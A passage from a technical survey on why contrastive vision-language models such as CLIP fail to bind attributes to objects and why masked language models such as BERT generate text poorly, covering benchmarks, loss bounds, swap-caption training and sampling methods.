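These scenes are far simpler than photographs, and Lewis and colleagues caution that results may differ with realistic images. Delisle and Perona's own benchmark, CompoSET, partly addresses this with 1,776 items based on 80 realistic generated scenes, each with about 20 objects. The two images in an item differ by a single edit, which changes 8% of the pixels on average, compared with about 97% between the two photographs in a Winoground item. CompoSET uses the same scoring as Winoground, and all 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested had group scores below chance. The best, SigLIP 2, scored 13.9%.

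CompoSET compares two kinds of edit to the same scenes. When the edit gave one object a new colour, group scores ranged from 17% to 52%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less. A new colour introduces a word that fits only one of the images, while a swap leaves the same words in both captions. The models could therefore often detect a colour but not connect it to the right object.

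Scores this far below chance don't establish that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment, although Delisle and Perona conclude that they do. As with Winoground, because the two images are nearly identical, a model can easily score one of them higher with both captions. CLIP's 50% on PUG:SPARE also looks more like missing information than a preference for wrong answers.

The exception among the 22 models was DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed captions and scored 18.6% on colour exchanges. With only 104 such items, that score is indistinguishable from chance. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a group score of 2.8% for SigLIP 2 on a separate controlled test of colours.

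Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, got a group score of 42.5% on a sample of 200 CompoSET items, which shows that the edits are not too subtle for every model. It chose between two options at a time, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of models that compare vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also generative models, scored 13% and 12% under the same procedure, so being generative is not enough to do well.

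### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

A model can also pass a swap test by recognising word pairs from its training data. Jackets are often black and skies are often blue, so a model that has learned "black jacket" and "blue sky" as units may favour the caption that contains them, largely regardless of the picture.

In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), Peng, Uselis and colleagues divided synthetic items according to whether all, some or none of their attribute-object pairs had appeared in training. All nine versions of CLIP they tried were most accurate when all the pairs had appeared, less accurate when only some had, and least accurate when none had.

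Peng and colleagues then looked for the same shortcut in ARO's attribute items, using COCO as a stand-in for the training data of methods meant to improve binding. True captions overlapped with COCO's pairs 79.8% of the time, and swapped captions only 41.8%. Only 1.2% of the items, or about 345, contained no pair that occurs in COCO. When they kept only the items where either all or none of the pairs occurred in COCO, the ranking of methods changed. Accuracy was also lower on unseen pairs than on seen pairs in two other benchmarks, though those results were noisier.

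Lewis and colleagues had seen an extreme version of this when they trained CLIP further on their two-object scenes. Its accuracy was 87% on the 14 colour-shape combinations it trained on and 0.25% on eight new ones. Random guessing would have scored 20%, so the model was probably choosing familiar labels over correct ones.

Dual encoders don't have to fail in this way. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also found that CLIP's binding does not extend to new combinations, but that dual encoders trained from scratch on synthetic scenes were almost perfectly accurate on objects they had never seen when training covered enough of the possible objects.

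### What the sound tests establish

Among these tests, only the synthetic scenes and CompoSET rule out both passing from text alone and failing because of a blurred photograph. In PUG:SPARE, a model can't infer the answer from position or from how plausible a caption is. In CompoSET, a model that always prefers the more natural caption fails, because that caption is wrong for one of the two images.

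Both support the finding that the cosine between CLIP's image and caption vectors carries almost no usable information about which colour belongs to which object, even when the model detects both colours. CompoSET extends this finding to much larger and newer dual encoders. The evidence is weaker for relations than for attributes, because most of ARO's relation items are open to the plausibility objection, and Lewis and colleagues tested only four spatial relations among three shapes.

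The failure is therefore systematic and has persisted through several years of scaling, but these tests cannot establish that the contrastive loss causes it. All 22 models in that comparison are dual encoders, so the failure could equally come from that design or from their training captions.

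## Why contrastive training leaves word pairing unlearned

When CLIP trains on a photograph captioned "a red car and a blue dog", the wrong captions come from other photographs in the batch, such as "sunset over the harbour" or "a dog asleep on a red sofa". A model can reject nearly all of them by checking whether the words fit the picture. It needs to know which object is red only when the batch also contains "a blue car and a red dog", which almost never happens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this explanation along with their benchmark, and Lo has since turned it into a bound on how much the loss can reward binding attributes to objects.

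### The reward for binding

Lo simplifies the contrastive loss to one wrong caption at a time. Let $S(I,c)$ be the score that a model of any architecture gives to image $I$ with caption $c$. If $c$ is the true caption and $c^-$ the wrong one, the loss is

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=S(I,c)-S(I,c^-)$$

A model that gives the two captions the same score has a margin $m$ of 0 and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss approaches 0 as the margin grows.

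With probability $p$, the training procedure supplies a swap caption as the wrong caption, so it has the same words as the true one. Otherwise it supplies the caption of a random scene, which has the same words with probability $q$. In ordinary CLIP training, $p$ is 0.

Now take a model $S$ that binds, and make a copy of it that is blind to pairing. For any given image, the copy gives each caption the average of the scores that $S$ gives to all captions with those words, so "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" always get the same score. Lo compares the two models' losses in two cases:

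1. The wrong caption has the same words as the true one. The copy's margin is 0, so its loss is $\log 2$. The loss of $S$ cannot be below 0, so the copy does worse by at most $\log 2$. This case has a probability of at most $p+q$.
2. The wrong caption has different words. Suppose $S$ scores the true caption at least $\Delta$ higher than any such caption, and that captions with the same words differ by at most $R$ in score. Averaging moves each of the two scores by at most $R$, so the copy's margin is still at least $\Delta-2R$ and its loss is at most $e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$.

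Adding the two cases gives

$$L(\text{blind copy})-L(S)\;\le\;(p+q)\log 2+e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$$

The left-hand side is the total gain $S$ gets from binding. If one wrong caption in 10,000 has the same words as the true one, then $p+q=0.0001$ and the first term is about 0.00007. If half the wrong captions are swaps, the first term is about 0.35, which is half the loss of a model that guesses. The bound is informative only if the second term is also small, and $\Delta-2R$ must be at least 9.6 to bring that term below 0.00007.

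Lo checked the calculation in a simulated world of six objects and four attributes. The gap between the models grew linearly with $p$. The second term was not negligible in this world, but after Lo accounted for it, the contribution of the swap captions was within 0.006 of the predicted value.

Binding everything backwards also adds little to the loss. Consider a model that gives each caption the score that $S$ gives to its swap, so that it prefers "a blue car and a red dog" for the picture of the red car. On a swap caption, its margin is $-m$ instead of $m$, and $\ell(-m)-\ell(m)$ is exactly $m$. Its extra loss is therefore $p$ times the average margin, apart from small terms for accidental matches and for captions with other words. With $p=0.0001$ and an average margin of 2, this product is 0.0002. With $p=0$, only the small terms remain. The loss is nearly the same whether a model binds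 correctly, ignores pairing or reverses it, so a slight bias from the architecture or the training process could determine which it learns to do. Lo suggests this as a reason why some learned encoders score below chance on new pairs.

These figures are for a single wrong caption, but CLIP compares each image with 32,767 of them, and Lo has not proved the bound for that case. If accidental matches occurred once in 10,000 captions, a CLIP batch would contain about three for each image. A blind model that cannot separate the true caption from $n$ others with the same words has a loss of about $\log(1+n)$, so learning binding could reduce the loss by more than 1, which is a large reduction. (Some of the matches would be repeats of the true caption, and binding does not help with those.) The reduction is negligible at CLIP's batch size only if matches are far rarer than one in 32,768. Lo assumes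 this is true of web captions, which is plausible given how long and varied they are. At one match in 100 million captions, a batch would contain about 0.0003 matches per image.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, reach a related conclusion for unlimited training data. They prove that if one text encoder achieves the best possible loss, another also achieves it while giving some captions the same vectors as their swaps. Lo observes that the true optimum does bind, but under different assumptions. In Lo's setting, a blind model can tie with the optimum only if captions with the same words never meet in training, and otherwise it is very slightly worse. Neither result establishes which of these nearly equal solutions training will find, which Lo lists as an open problem.

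### Whether a dual encoder can bind at all

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that dual encoders are incapable of binding, in which case a small reward for learning it would hardly matter. They ignore how CLIP is trained, assume perfect encoders that can place every image and caption anywhere on the unit sphere, and ask whether any placement could meet a list of conditions. One condition is that an image of two objects must score higher with the name of either object than with the name of an absent one. Another is that images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings must have different vectors. They conclude that no placement that represents basic content correctly can also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. They propose replacing the cosine with a small network that takes in the similarity of every word to every patch of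 the image.

The paper's argument about binding relies on a lemma that the vector for an image of two objects must be the sum of the vectors for the separate objects, rescaled to length 1. The lemma comes from finding the vector that is as similar as possible to the two objects in the image and as dissimilar as possible to all the others. The vectors for all the objects roughly cancel out when added together, which leaves the sum of the two. Sums are a problem for binding because adding the parts for "red", "blue", "car" and "dog" gives the same total whichever colour goes with which object.

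However, the condition requires only that present objects outrank absent ones, whereas the lemma requires a particular sum to reach its maximum. Many vectors can satisfy the ranking without reaching that maximum. For example, if the vectors are plain sums, the two scenes with the car and the dog have the same vector. An extra dimension can separate them. In that dimension, every single-object caption has the value 0, the image and caption of the red car and blue dog have 0.1, and the image and caption of the swapped scene have −0.1. When all the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the first image's scores with "car", "dog" and every absent object shrink by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But the image now scores 1 with its own caption and 0.98 with the swapped scene's caption.

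Lo proves a much more general result by first placing the object names so that a flat boundary can separate any group of up to $k$ of them from the rest. An image vector can then point anywhere within a region of directions and still rank the right objects first. Each scene gets its own direction in that region, which its image and caption share. The image therefore scores 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with every other caption, including the swapped one.

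Lo's proof answers Kang and colleagues' argument about binding, because their lemma uses only the ranking condition, which Lo keeps. But they also require images of one object with different attributes to be more alike than images of different objects, and Lo leaves open whether that condition could cause a real conflict when there are many objects and few dimensions. The proof also doesn't cover negation or spatial relations.

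A placement of this kind is a lookup table, which no one would expect a network to learn. Lo also gives a more natural construction. Each object and each colour gets a random vector of 1s and −1s. The vector for "red car" is the product of the vectors for "red" and "car", entry by entry, and the vector for a scene is the sum of these products, rescaled. Multiplying before adding keeps the pairs distinct, because red × car + blue × dog differs from blue × car + red × dog. For scenes of $k$ objects, the true caption scores about $2/k$ higher than the swapped caption. In simulations with 4,096 dimensions, the margins were 0.9995 for two objects and 0.2493 for eight.

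This construction is limited when descriptions contain phrases inside phrases. Lo shows that if each phrase combines $b$ parts, the margin falls to $2b^{-D}$ at depth $D$ in the ideal case, so it halves with every level of two-part phrases. With CLIP's 512 dimensions, the margin becomes indistinguishable from noise after two levels. That might matter for long sentences, but "a red car and a blue dog" needs only one level.

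The dual encoders trained from scratch in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* learned such a solution with a contrastive loss. Each dual encoder consisted of two transformers of about 20 million parameters each. The scenes contained up to two objects, each defined by features such as colour and shape. Every object in the test scenes had a combination of features that no training object had, and the wrong answers swapped features between the two objects.

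Accuracy depended on the share of possible objects the model had seen. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they bound features reliably, and with 2,500 or more they needed about 30%. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. Across about 500 trained models, a formula with products of features, much like Lo's construction, predicted the vectors more accurately in models that did better on new objects.

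These models had an easier task than CLIP. In the main experiments, the "images" were sequences of symbols, and each "caption" named a single object or feature instead of describing the whole scene. Even so, the experiments show that separate encoders, cosine similarity and a contrastive loss are not together enough to prevent binding.

### What web captions leave out

In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) kept the contrastive loss and varied only the data. Their images contain one or two handwritten digits on a black grid. Each digit has six attributes, including size, rotation and one of seven colours, and a template turns these into a caption. They trained small CLIP models from scratch on many versions of this dataset and tested whether the models scored the true caption higher than one with a single attribute swapped. They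 counted only images where the model had recognised the attribute on both digits, so that recognition errors would not be counted as binding errors.

To make one version realistic, they examined 100 images from a large web dataset and matched four of its properties:

- how often an image contains more than one object
- how often the caption mentions the second object
- how many attributes the caption gives for each object
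- how often one object stands out, so that people describe it first or describe nothing else, which they call saliency bias

In the "ideal" version, every image and caption had two objects, neither object stood out, and captions gave 3.5 attributes per object on average. The table shows binding accuracy for four of the six attributes, where chance is 50%.

| Training data | Model and batch | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness |
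|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | small | 50.5% | 54.5% | 50.9% | 50.1% |
| Realistic | large | 54.7% | 65.5% | 74.0% | 55.4% |
| Realistic, with swap captions | small | 77.1% | 75.7% | 74.8% | 62.4% |
| Ideal | small | 94.7% | 91.3% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| Ideal | large | 100% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

With realistic data, a batch 16 times larger and vectors eight times longer helped with rotation but did little for colour. Adding swap captions helped more, but accuracy stayed far below what the ideal data achieved without them. The other two attributes were fractures and swellings in the digits' strokes. With ideal data, the small model's accuracy was only 62% on fractures and 66% on swellings, while the large model's was at least 98% on both.

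Gurung and colleagues also varied the properties one at a time. Binding improved as more images and captions had two objects. It was best at about 3.5 attributes per object, because pairing rarely matters when captions mention few attributes, and when they mention many, the words alone are specific enough to identify the image. Saliency bias hurt binding even at low levels, and binding was very poor once more than three quarters of the images had a salient object, as more than 90% did in the web sample. A model trained on such data can match most captions by representing only the main object.

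At its natural level, saliency bias had such a strong effect that the other properties mattered less. Gurung and colleagues suspect that it is one of the main obstacles on real data too, but they could test this only with digits, and they treated an object as salient if it was in the centre. The same trends appeared for digit-attribute combinations the models had never seen, so the models were not just memorising pairs.

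The success of small models on ideal data is a little surprising in light of Lo's bound. These models trained with batches of 16, and two captions in a batch will seldom have exactly the same words when each lists several attributes for each of two digits. The reward from such matches must have been tiny, yet the models learned to bind colour almost 95% of the time. The likely explanation is the bound's second term, which is small only when captions with different words are easy to reject. With only ten digits and 19 attribute values, many captions share most of their words, and knowing which attribute goes with which digit should help to tell them apart. If so, the bound describes web captions better than captions built from a small vocabulary like this one.

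### Captioning in place of contrast

A captioner's loss can reward binding without comparing captions. Suppose the image shows a red car and a blue dog, and the caption so far is "a red". A captioner that represents only that the image contains red, blue, a car and a dog has to divide its probability between "car" and "dog". If it gives each of them one half, its loss on that word is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while a captioner that binds can have a loss close to 0. Binding can therefore lower the loss by about 0.69 on every caption of this kind. It can lower a contrastive model's loss by that much only when the wrong captions include one with the same words.

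The reduction in loss is smaller when the text already hints at the next word. After "the black", for example, "jacket" is more likely than "sky" whatever the picture shows. Captions that mention only one object offer no such reduction. Poor captions should therefore also weaken the incentive to learn word pairing in captioning, but they would not make it depend on a rare coincidence.

The matched comparison by Tschannen and colleagues is the closest test of this. On the attribute items in ARO, accuracy rose from 55.4% with contrastive training to 85.7% with captioning. A captioner they trained without images scored 83.7%, so nearly all the apparent improvement could come from knowing which captions are plausible English.

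They put more weight on SugarCrepe because, they say, a model without images does no better than chance on it, but Udandarao and colleagues' text-only model does much better than chance. The last column of the table gives scores without images, using Tschannen and colleagues' captioner for ARO and Udandarao and colleagues' model for SugarCrepe.

| Test | Contrastive | Captioner | Without images |
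|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 55.4% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| ARO, relations | 39.8% | 86.7% | 86.2% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 67.1% | 85.7% | 76.7% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 61.8% | 80.5% | 75.2% |
| SugarCrepe, added attributes | 76.0% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| SugarCrepe, added objects | 83.5% | 98.8% | 97.5% |

Tschannen and colleagues describe the items with additions as essentially solved by captioners, but a model can solve them just as well without the image. On the swaps, however, the captioner beat the text-only model by 9 points for attributes and 5 for objects, so it probably uses the image to some extent. These margins are much smaller than the 19-point gaps between the captioner and the contrastive model, and they are only rough because the text-only model had different training data.

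Two further results fit this account of what each loss rewards. The contrastive model scored higher than the captioner, 93.7% against 90.0%, when the false caption replaced one object with another, which a model can detect by recognising objects alone. A captioner that always predicted words one after another scored 88.9% on ARO's attributes, against 85.7% for the version in the table, which had to predict all the words at once in three quarters of its training examples. When a model predicts "car" without the previous word, "red", as input, learning the pairing improves its prediction less. The difference between the two captioners is small, though, and it was reversed on SugarCrepe's object swaps.

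Even the part of the improvement that comes from the image isn't clearly due to the loss, because the architecture changed too. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the contrastive model's text network access to the image, as the captioner's has, or by restricting the captioner to one image vector.

### Training on swap captions

NegCLIP keeps the contrastive loss and raises $p$ directly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made it by continuing CLIP's training on captioned COCO photographs, adding wrong captions in which software had swapped attributes, objects or relations. Lo found that this raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps from 61% to 76%. The gain is substantial, but NegCLIP still only matches the model that had no images.

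The size of the reward seems to explain only part of the problem, since raising $p$ does not solve it. Lo reports a companion study on COCO captions that raised $p$, the share of swaps among the wrong captions, from 0 to 1. Accuracy on swaps rose only from 62% to 70%, with smaller gains as $p$ grew. Gurung and colleagues' models trained on swap captions show a similar shortfall, reaching 77% for colour.

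A model may be able to lower its loss from the text alone, without learning binding. Captions that software has rearranged are often odd, and a text encoder can learn to place odd captions far from every image. This would explain why NegCLIP did much better on swaps made by the older methods than on the fluent ones in SugarCrepe. It can't explain the result with digits, because a green 6 is no odder than a red one. The captions are a more likely cause there, since the software has nothing to swap in a caption that mentions only one object.

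Swap training also has side effects. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) measured them for a range of models in *No Hard Negatives Required*. NegCLIP classified 55.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.3% for the CLIP model of the same size. CE-CLIP and DAC, two other methods that train on artificial wrong captions, scored 73% to 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps, but only 31% to 34% on the swaps in SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption. On the same SugarCrepe++ swaps, ordinary CLIP scored 45.7% and NegCLIP 53.4%. CE-CLIP and DAC seem to have learned to penalise certain changes of wording, including some that don't change the meaning.

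### Matching phrases instead of whole captions

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no false captions. They agree that a list of words is enough to pick out the image when the caption is long, so they also train the model to match each image with the short noun phrases in its caption, such as "a red couch". The words alone identify the image less reliably when the phrase is short. Suppose one image in ten contains something red and, independently, one in a hundred contains a couch. In a batch of 768, the size they used, almost one image on average would contain both. A model that ignores pairing would wrongly accept the phrase for that image unless the couch is the red thing. In Lo's terms, short phrases raise the rate of accidental matches, $q$, which makes binding worth learning.

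A second term added to the loss uses each phrase to select the relevant parts of the image, then compares the phrase with those parts. The term applies only in training, so the finished model is still an ordinary dual encoder that compares images and text by cosine similarity.

Pham and colleagues trained two copies of SigLIP on the same three million images with short, detailed captions, one with the standard loss and the other with their additions. This kind of control is rare in this literature.

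| Model | SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | SugarCrepe, swapped objects | SugarCrepe++, all swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 71.5% | 60.0% | 48.0% | 76.1% |
| Same new data, standard loss | 74.2% | 65.3% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| Same new data, added losses | 78.8% | 67.3% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

The last two rows differ only in the loss, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence here that the loss affects binding. Changing the loss added 4.6 points on attribute swaps, 2 on object swaps and 5.4 on SugarCrepe++. Nearly all the gain on attribute swaps came from matching phrases, since accuracy reached 78.5% without the second addition. The new captions alone had added 2.7 points on attribute swaps and 5.3 on object swaps.

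Pham and colleagues attribute part of the failure to architecture, arguing that compressing all of an image's patches into one vector completely destroys the association between attributes and objects. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear probes recovered those associations from CLIP's final vectors, so this claim is too strong. Binding may still be easier to learn before the patches are compressed than after. The second addition is meant to encourage this earlier learning, but it contributed only 0.3 points on attribute swaps and 0.8 on object swaps.

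SigLIP 2, another dual encoder, combines the contrastive loss with other training tasks. Pham and colleagues found that it scored 71.9% on SugarCrepe's swaps, compared with 65.8% for a SigLIP model of the same size. This fits the idea that other losses can teach a dual encoder something about binding, although the two models differ in more than their losses.

### How far the loss is to blame

Gurung and colleagues removed the failure to learn word pairing by changing only the data, which by the standard set out earlier counts against treating it as a blind spot of the contrastive loss in general. It is more defensible to say that contrastive training leaves pairing unlearned when the captions rarely require it, as is the case with web captions. The loss and the captions are both responsible, because the loss rewards pairing only through the comparisons that the captions supply.

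If this narrower claim is right, a different loss should do better on the same poor captions. Pham and colleagues' control supports that, but it closed only a small part of the gap to human accuracy, which is at least 99% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The potential gain from captioning is larger but less certain, because models do well on these tests even without images. A decisive experiment would be to train a captioner and a contrastive model on Gurung and colleagues' realistic digits, where every combination is equally plausible and the text alone doesn't reveal the answer. If the captioner bound colours to digits while receiving the image as a single vector, that would mean the contrastive loss causes most of the failure. If the captioner also stayed near 50%, the captions would be the main cause.

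## Why masked language models generate text poorly

A next-word model can generate text directly by drawing a first word from its distribution, then a second word given the first, and so on. The product of the probabilities of these words is the probability of the whole text. BERT's loss doesn't define a way to generate text or a probability for a whole sentence, so generating text from BERT requires adding a *sampler*, a procedure that turns predictions into text.

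### Scoring a sentence one word at a time

The usual substitute for the log-probability of a sentence is the *pseudo-log-likelihood*. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, compute it by hiding each word in turn and adding up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the true words:

$$\text{PLL}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t})$$

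Here $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with only word $t$ hidden. For "a red car and a blue dog", BERT makes seven predictions, one for each word given the other six.

This sum, the pseudo-log-likelihood, is not the logarithm of a probability. Suppose the only two-word texts are "New York" and "Los Angeles", and they are equally common. Each word can be predicted with certainty from the other, so both texts have a pseudo-log-likelihood of 0. That corresponds to a probability of 1 for each text instead of the true 1/2, because the sum counts the dependence between the two words twice.

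Although BERT has trouble producing good sentences, it recognises them about as well as a comparable next-word model. Salazar and colleagues used it to help choose among 100 candidate transcriptions from a speech recogniser. The larger BERT model reduced the word error rate on clean recordings from 7.26% to 5.25%. GPT-2, a next-word model of similar size trained on more than twice as much text, reduced it to 5.30%.

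### Gibbs sampling from BERT

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, produced text from BERT with *Gibbs sampling*, a standard statistical method that redraws one variable at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. Choose a length and put a mask symbol at every position.
2. Pick a position at random and mask it, whatever it contains.
3. Draw a word for that position from BERT's 100 most probable candidates.
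4. Put the word in place and return to step 2, many times over.

Each model generated 1,000 texts of 40 tokens for comparison with texts from OpenAI's first GPT. Self-BLEU measures how much each text overlaps with the others from the same source, so a lower score means more variety. Human judges rated the fluency of 100 texts per model on a four-point scale.

| Source of text | Self-BLEU | Fluency |
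|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 10.1 | 2.65 |
| BERT, larger version | 9.4 | 2.37 |
| GPT | 40.0 | 2.80 |
| Wikipedia articles | 9.8 | not rated |
| Novels | 12.5 | not rated |

BERT's texts were about as varied as human writing, and they were much more varied but slightly less fluent than GPT's. One BERT sample begins "the nearest regional centre is alemanno, with another connection to potenza and maradona", which is grammatical but treats a footballer's name as a place. The smaller BERT, which is about the same size as GPT, scored only 0.15 points lower in fluency. GPT was also trained only on novels, while BERT's training data included Wikipedia as well. The larger BERT did worse than the smaller one, so a better masked model did not necessarily generate better text under this procedure.

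Gibbs sampling is guaranteed to sample correctly only if all the predictions come from one joint distribution, a single assignment of probabilities to whole texts. Wang and Cho argued that BERT defines such a distribution, a Markov random field, which they built by multiplying BERT's one-word predictions and rescaling the result. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) shows that the one-word predictions of this distribution can differ from BERT's own. A sampler that uses BERT's predictions may therefore not be drawing from this distribution.

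### Predictions that contradict each other

BERT's predictions need not fit any joint distribution at all. Take a phrase with two blanks, where the first word is "red" or "blue" and the second is "car" or "dog". Suppose a masked model makes these predictions:

| Visible word | Hidden word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| red | second | car 0.9, dog 0.1 |
| blue | second | car 0.1, dog 0.9 |
| car | first | red 0.6, blue 0.4 |
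| dog | first | red 0.4, blue 0.6 |

Any joint distribution over the four phrases has a single *odds ratio*:

$$\frac{P(\text{red car})\,P(\text{blue dog})}{P(\text{red dog})\,P(\text{blue car})}$$

The predictions for the second word imply that "red car" is 9 times as probable as "red dog", and that "blue dog" is 9 times as probable as "blue car", which gives an odds ratio of 81. The predictions for the first word imply that "red car" is only 1.5 times as probable as "blue car", and "blue dog" 1.5 times as probable as "red dog". This gives an odds ratio of 2.25, and no joint distribution can have both values.

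Gibbs sampling still runs with these predictions, but its output depends on which word it redrew last. The phrase is "red car" or "blue dog" 90% of the time just after it redraws the second word, but only 60% of the time just after it redraws the first. If it chooses which word to redraw at random each time, the long-run figure is 75%, which matches neither set of predictions.

A masked model's predictions can contradict each other because they involve more independent probabilities than a joint distribution does. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) counts both. For texts of $L$ words from a vocabulary of $V$, a joint distribution has $V^L-1$ independent probabilities, while the predictions of each word from all the others have $L(V^L-V^{L-1})$. With two words and two choices for each, that is 3 against 4. A next-word model also has 3 in this case, one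 for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word, so its predictions always define a joint distribution, even before training.

A model that minimised the masked loss perfectly would make consistent predictions, because it would give each hidden word its true conditional probability, and those probabilities all come from one distribution, that of the language. But the loss scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't penalise an imperfect model for predictions that contradict each other.

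Young and colleagues measured the disagreement in RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training. They collected 7,431 sets of four word pairs that fit the same context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Each set involves eight predictions, which must satisfy the odds-ratio equation above to be consistent. They calculated one prediction from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's own. On average the two differed by a factor of about 2.3 for the smaller RoBERTa and 2.2 for the larger, and some of the calculated values were greater than 1, so they could not be probabilities. These factors depend on how they chose the word pairs, which they admit was somewhat unprincipled.

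Researchers also tested UL2, a masked model with 20 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one variant, they hid the last few words of the question along with the answer, then supplied those words as the start of the model's output. This changed the masking pattern but not the information. Across patterns of this kind, UL2 gave different answers to two versions of the same question 14% of the time on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Taking the most confident answer from several versions often raised accuracy, which suggests that the contradictions are partly noise.

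### Recovering a joint distribution

Torroba Hennigen and Kim tried to repair the contradictions after training. They worked with only two hidden words at a time because the calculation for whole sentences would be too large to carry out. They compared four ways to get a joint distribution for the pair. The table gives the perplexity of the smaller BERT on pairs of adjacent words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

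| Joint distribution for the pair | Everyday scenes (SNLI) | News summaries (XSUM) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide both words and multiply the two predictions | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| Markov random field | 126.1 | 47.6 |
| Exact reconstruction, valid if predictions are consistent | 589.0 | 174.3 |
| Nearest consistent distribution | 21.6 | 8.4 |

The third method would recover the true joint distribution if BERT's predictions agreed with each other, and its very poor scores are further evidence that they do not. The Markov random field also scored worse than multiplying the two predictions, except with the larger BERT, where it scored better on both datasets.

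The last method finds the joint distribution whose one-word predictions are closest to BERT's. In the example with the car and the dog, it would produce a distribution in which 75% of phrases are "red car" or "blue dog". The method more than tripled BERT's average probability per word on everyday scenes without retraining, so BERT's weights contain much of the information needed to choose two words that go together. That information is difficult to extract, since each pair took more than 28,000 runs of the model.

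### Filling several blanks at once

The first row of that table shows a separate fault. When BERT sees two blanks, it gives one distribution for each, and multiplying them treats the words as independent. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, BERT should give "New" and "Los" a probability of 1/2 each in the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 1/2 each in the second. Both predictions are correct. Yet drawing the two words separately yields each of these a quarter of the time:

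- New York
- Los Angeles
- New Angeles
- Los York

When the model fills both blanks independently, half the samples mix the two cities. Better training would not help, because a perfect model would make the same two predictions. Filling one blank and showing the model the result before it fills the other helps, because "York" has a probability of 1 once "New" is in place.

The same assumption raises the lowest possible loss for this text. With both words hidden, that minimum is $2\log 2$, or 1.39, because each word contributes $\log 2$. A next-word model can reach $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the second word adds no loss once the first is known.

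Torroba Hennigen and Kim's results fit this explanation. In sentences about everyday scenes, multiplying the predictions for two hidden words gave a perplexity of 19.0 when the words were in random positions and 74.7 when they were adjacent. Neighbouring words depend on each other more, so treating them as independent causes larger errors.

Gibbs sampling avoids the problem by changing one word at a time, but it is slow. Most practical samplers for masked models fill several blanks in each step, which is faster but allows some mixing.

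### Starting from a blank page

Training also does not prepare BERT to start a text. About one token in eight is masked in a typical training input, but a sampler that starts from nothing gives BERT an input made entirely of masks.

*BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (Amador Díaz López, 2026) measured how well BERT fills in text as more of it is masked. The study masked part of each of 256 Wikipedia passages, each 128 tokens long, and used the smaller BERT, with no further training, to fill in the masked tokens over 16 passes. In each pass the model predicted every remaining masked token, and the sampler kept the most probable predictions. The paper scored the results with MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated text with that of real text. A higher score means the two are more alike.

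| Tokens masked | Recovered correctly | MAUVE | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61.0% | 0.899 | 1.1% |
| 45% | 37.5% | 0.415 | 1.0% |
| 75% | 12.6% | 0.168 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 0.015 | 36.7% |
| 100% | 1.9% | 0.004 | 62.4% |

The repetition is a better sign of failure than the fall in recovered tokens, which isn't a fault in itself because no model could guess a particular Wikipedia passage with every token masked. At full masking, most four-token sequences were repeats, and the text hardly resembled real writing.

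But the masking rate can't be the whole cause. Wang and Cho also began with nothing but masks, and the smaller BERT wrote text that judges found nearly as fluent as GPT's. They sampled words and went back to revise them, whereas Amador Díaz López always took the most probable word and never changed it. Revision can make up for starting with only masks because, once Gibbs sampling has filled every position, each prediction is made with just one word masked, which is close to BERT's training conditions.

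The order in which the masked tokens were filled mattered less. With 45% of the tokens masked, filling in the most confident predictions first recovered 37.5% of the masked tokens, compared with 34.4% for left-to-right order and 33.6% for random order. Random order had the best MAUVE score, so the order that recovered the most tokens did not produce the most natural text.

Amador Díaz López then trained BERT further with ordinary masked prediction, masking only the answers to questions. Some examples had most or all of the answer masked. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the share of generated answers that matched none of the four options fell from 71% to 9%. Accuracy rose from 11.0% to 28.2%, but guessing among the options would score 25%, so BERT mainly learned to produce an answer in the right form. The larger version of RoBERTa reached 44.2% after the same training, which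 suggests that the smaller BERT scored low more because it lacked knowledge than because of how it generates text.

The improvement was clearer on paraphrasing, where BERT's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text, rose from 0.101 to 0.583. DiffusionBERT, an earlier model that started from BERT and was trained explicitly for generation, scored higher on both ROUGE-L (0.585) and BLEU (0.242, against 0.163 for BERT), though its training and sampling were different. Ordinary masked prediction can therefore train BERT to write a short text in response to another, provided that most of the response is hidden during training. These experiments don't show that BERT could write well without a source text.

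### Training at every masking rate
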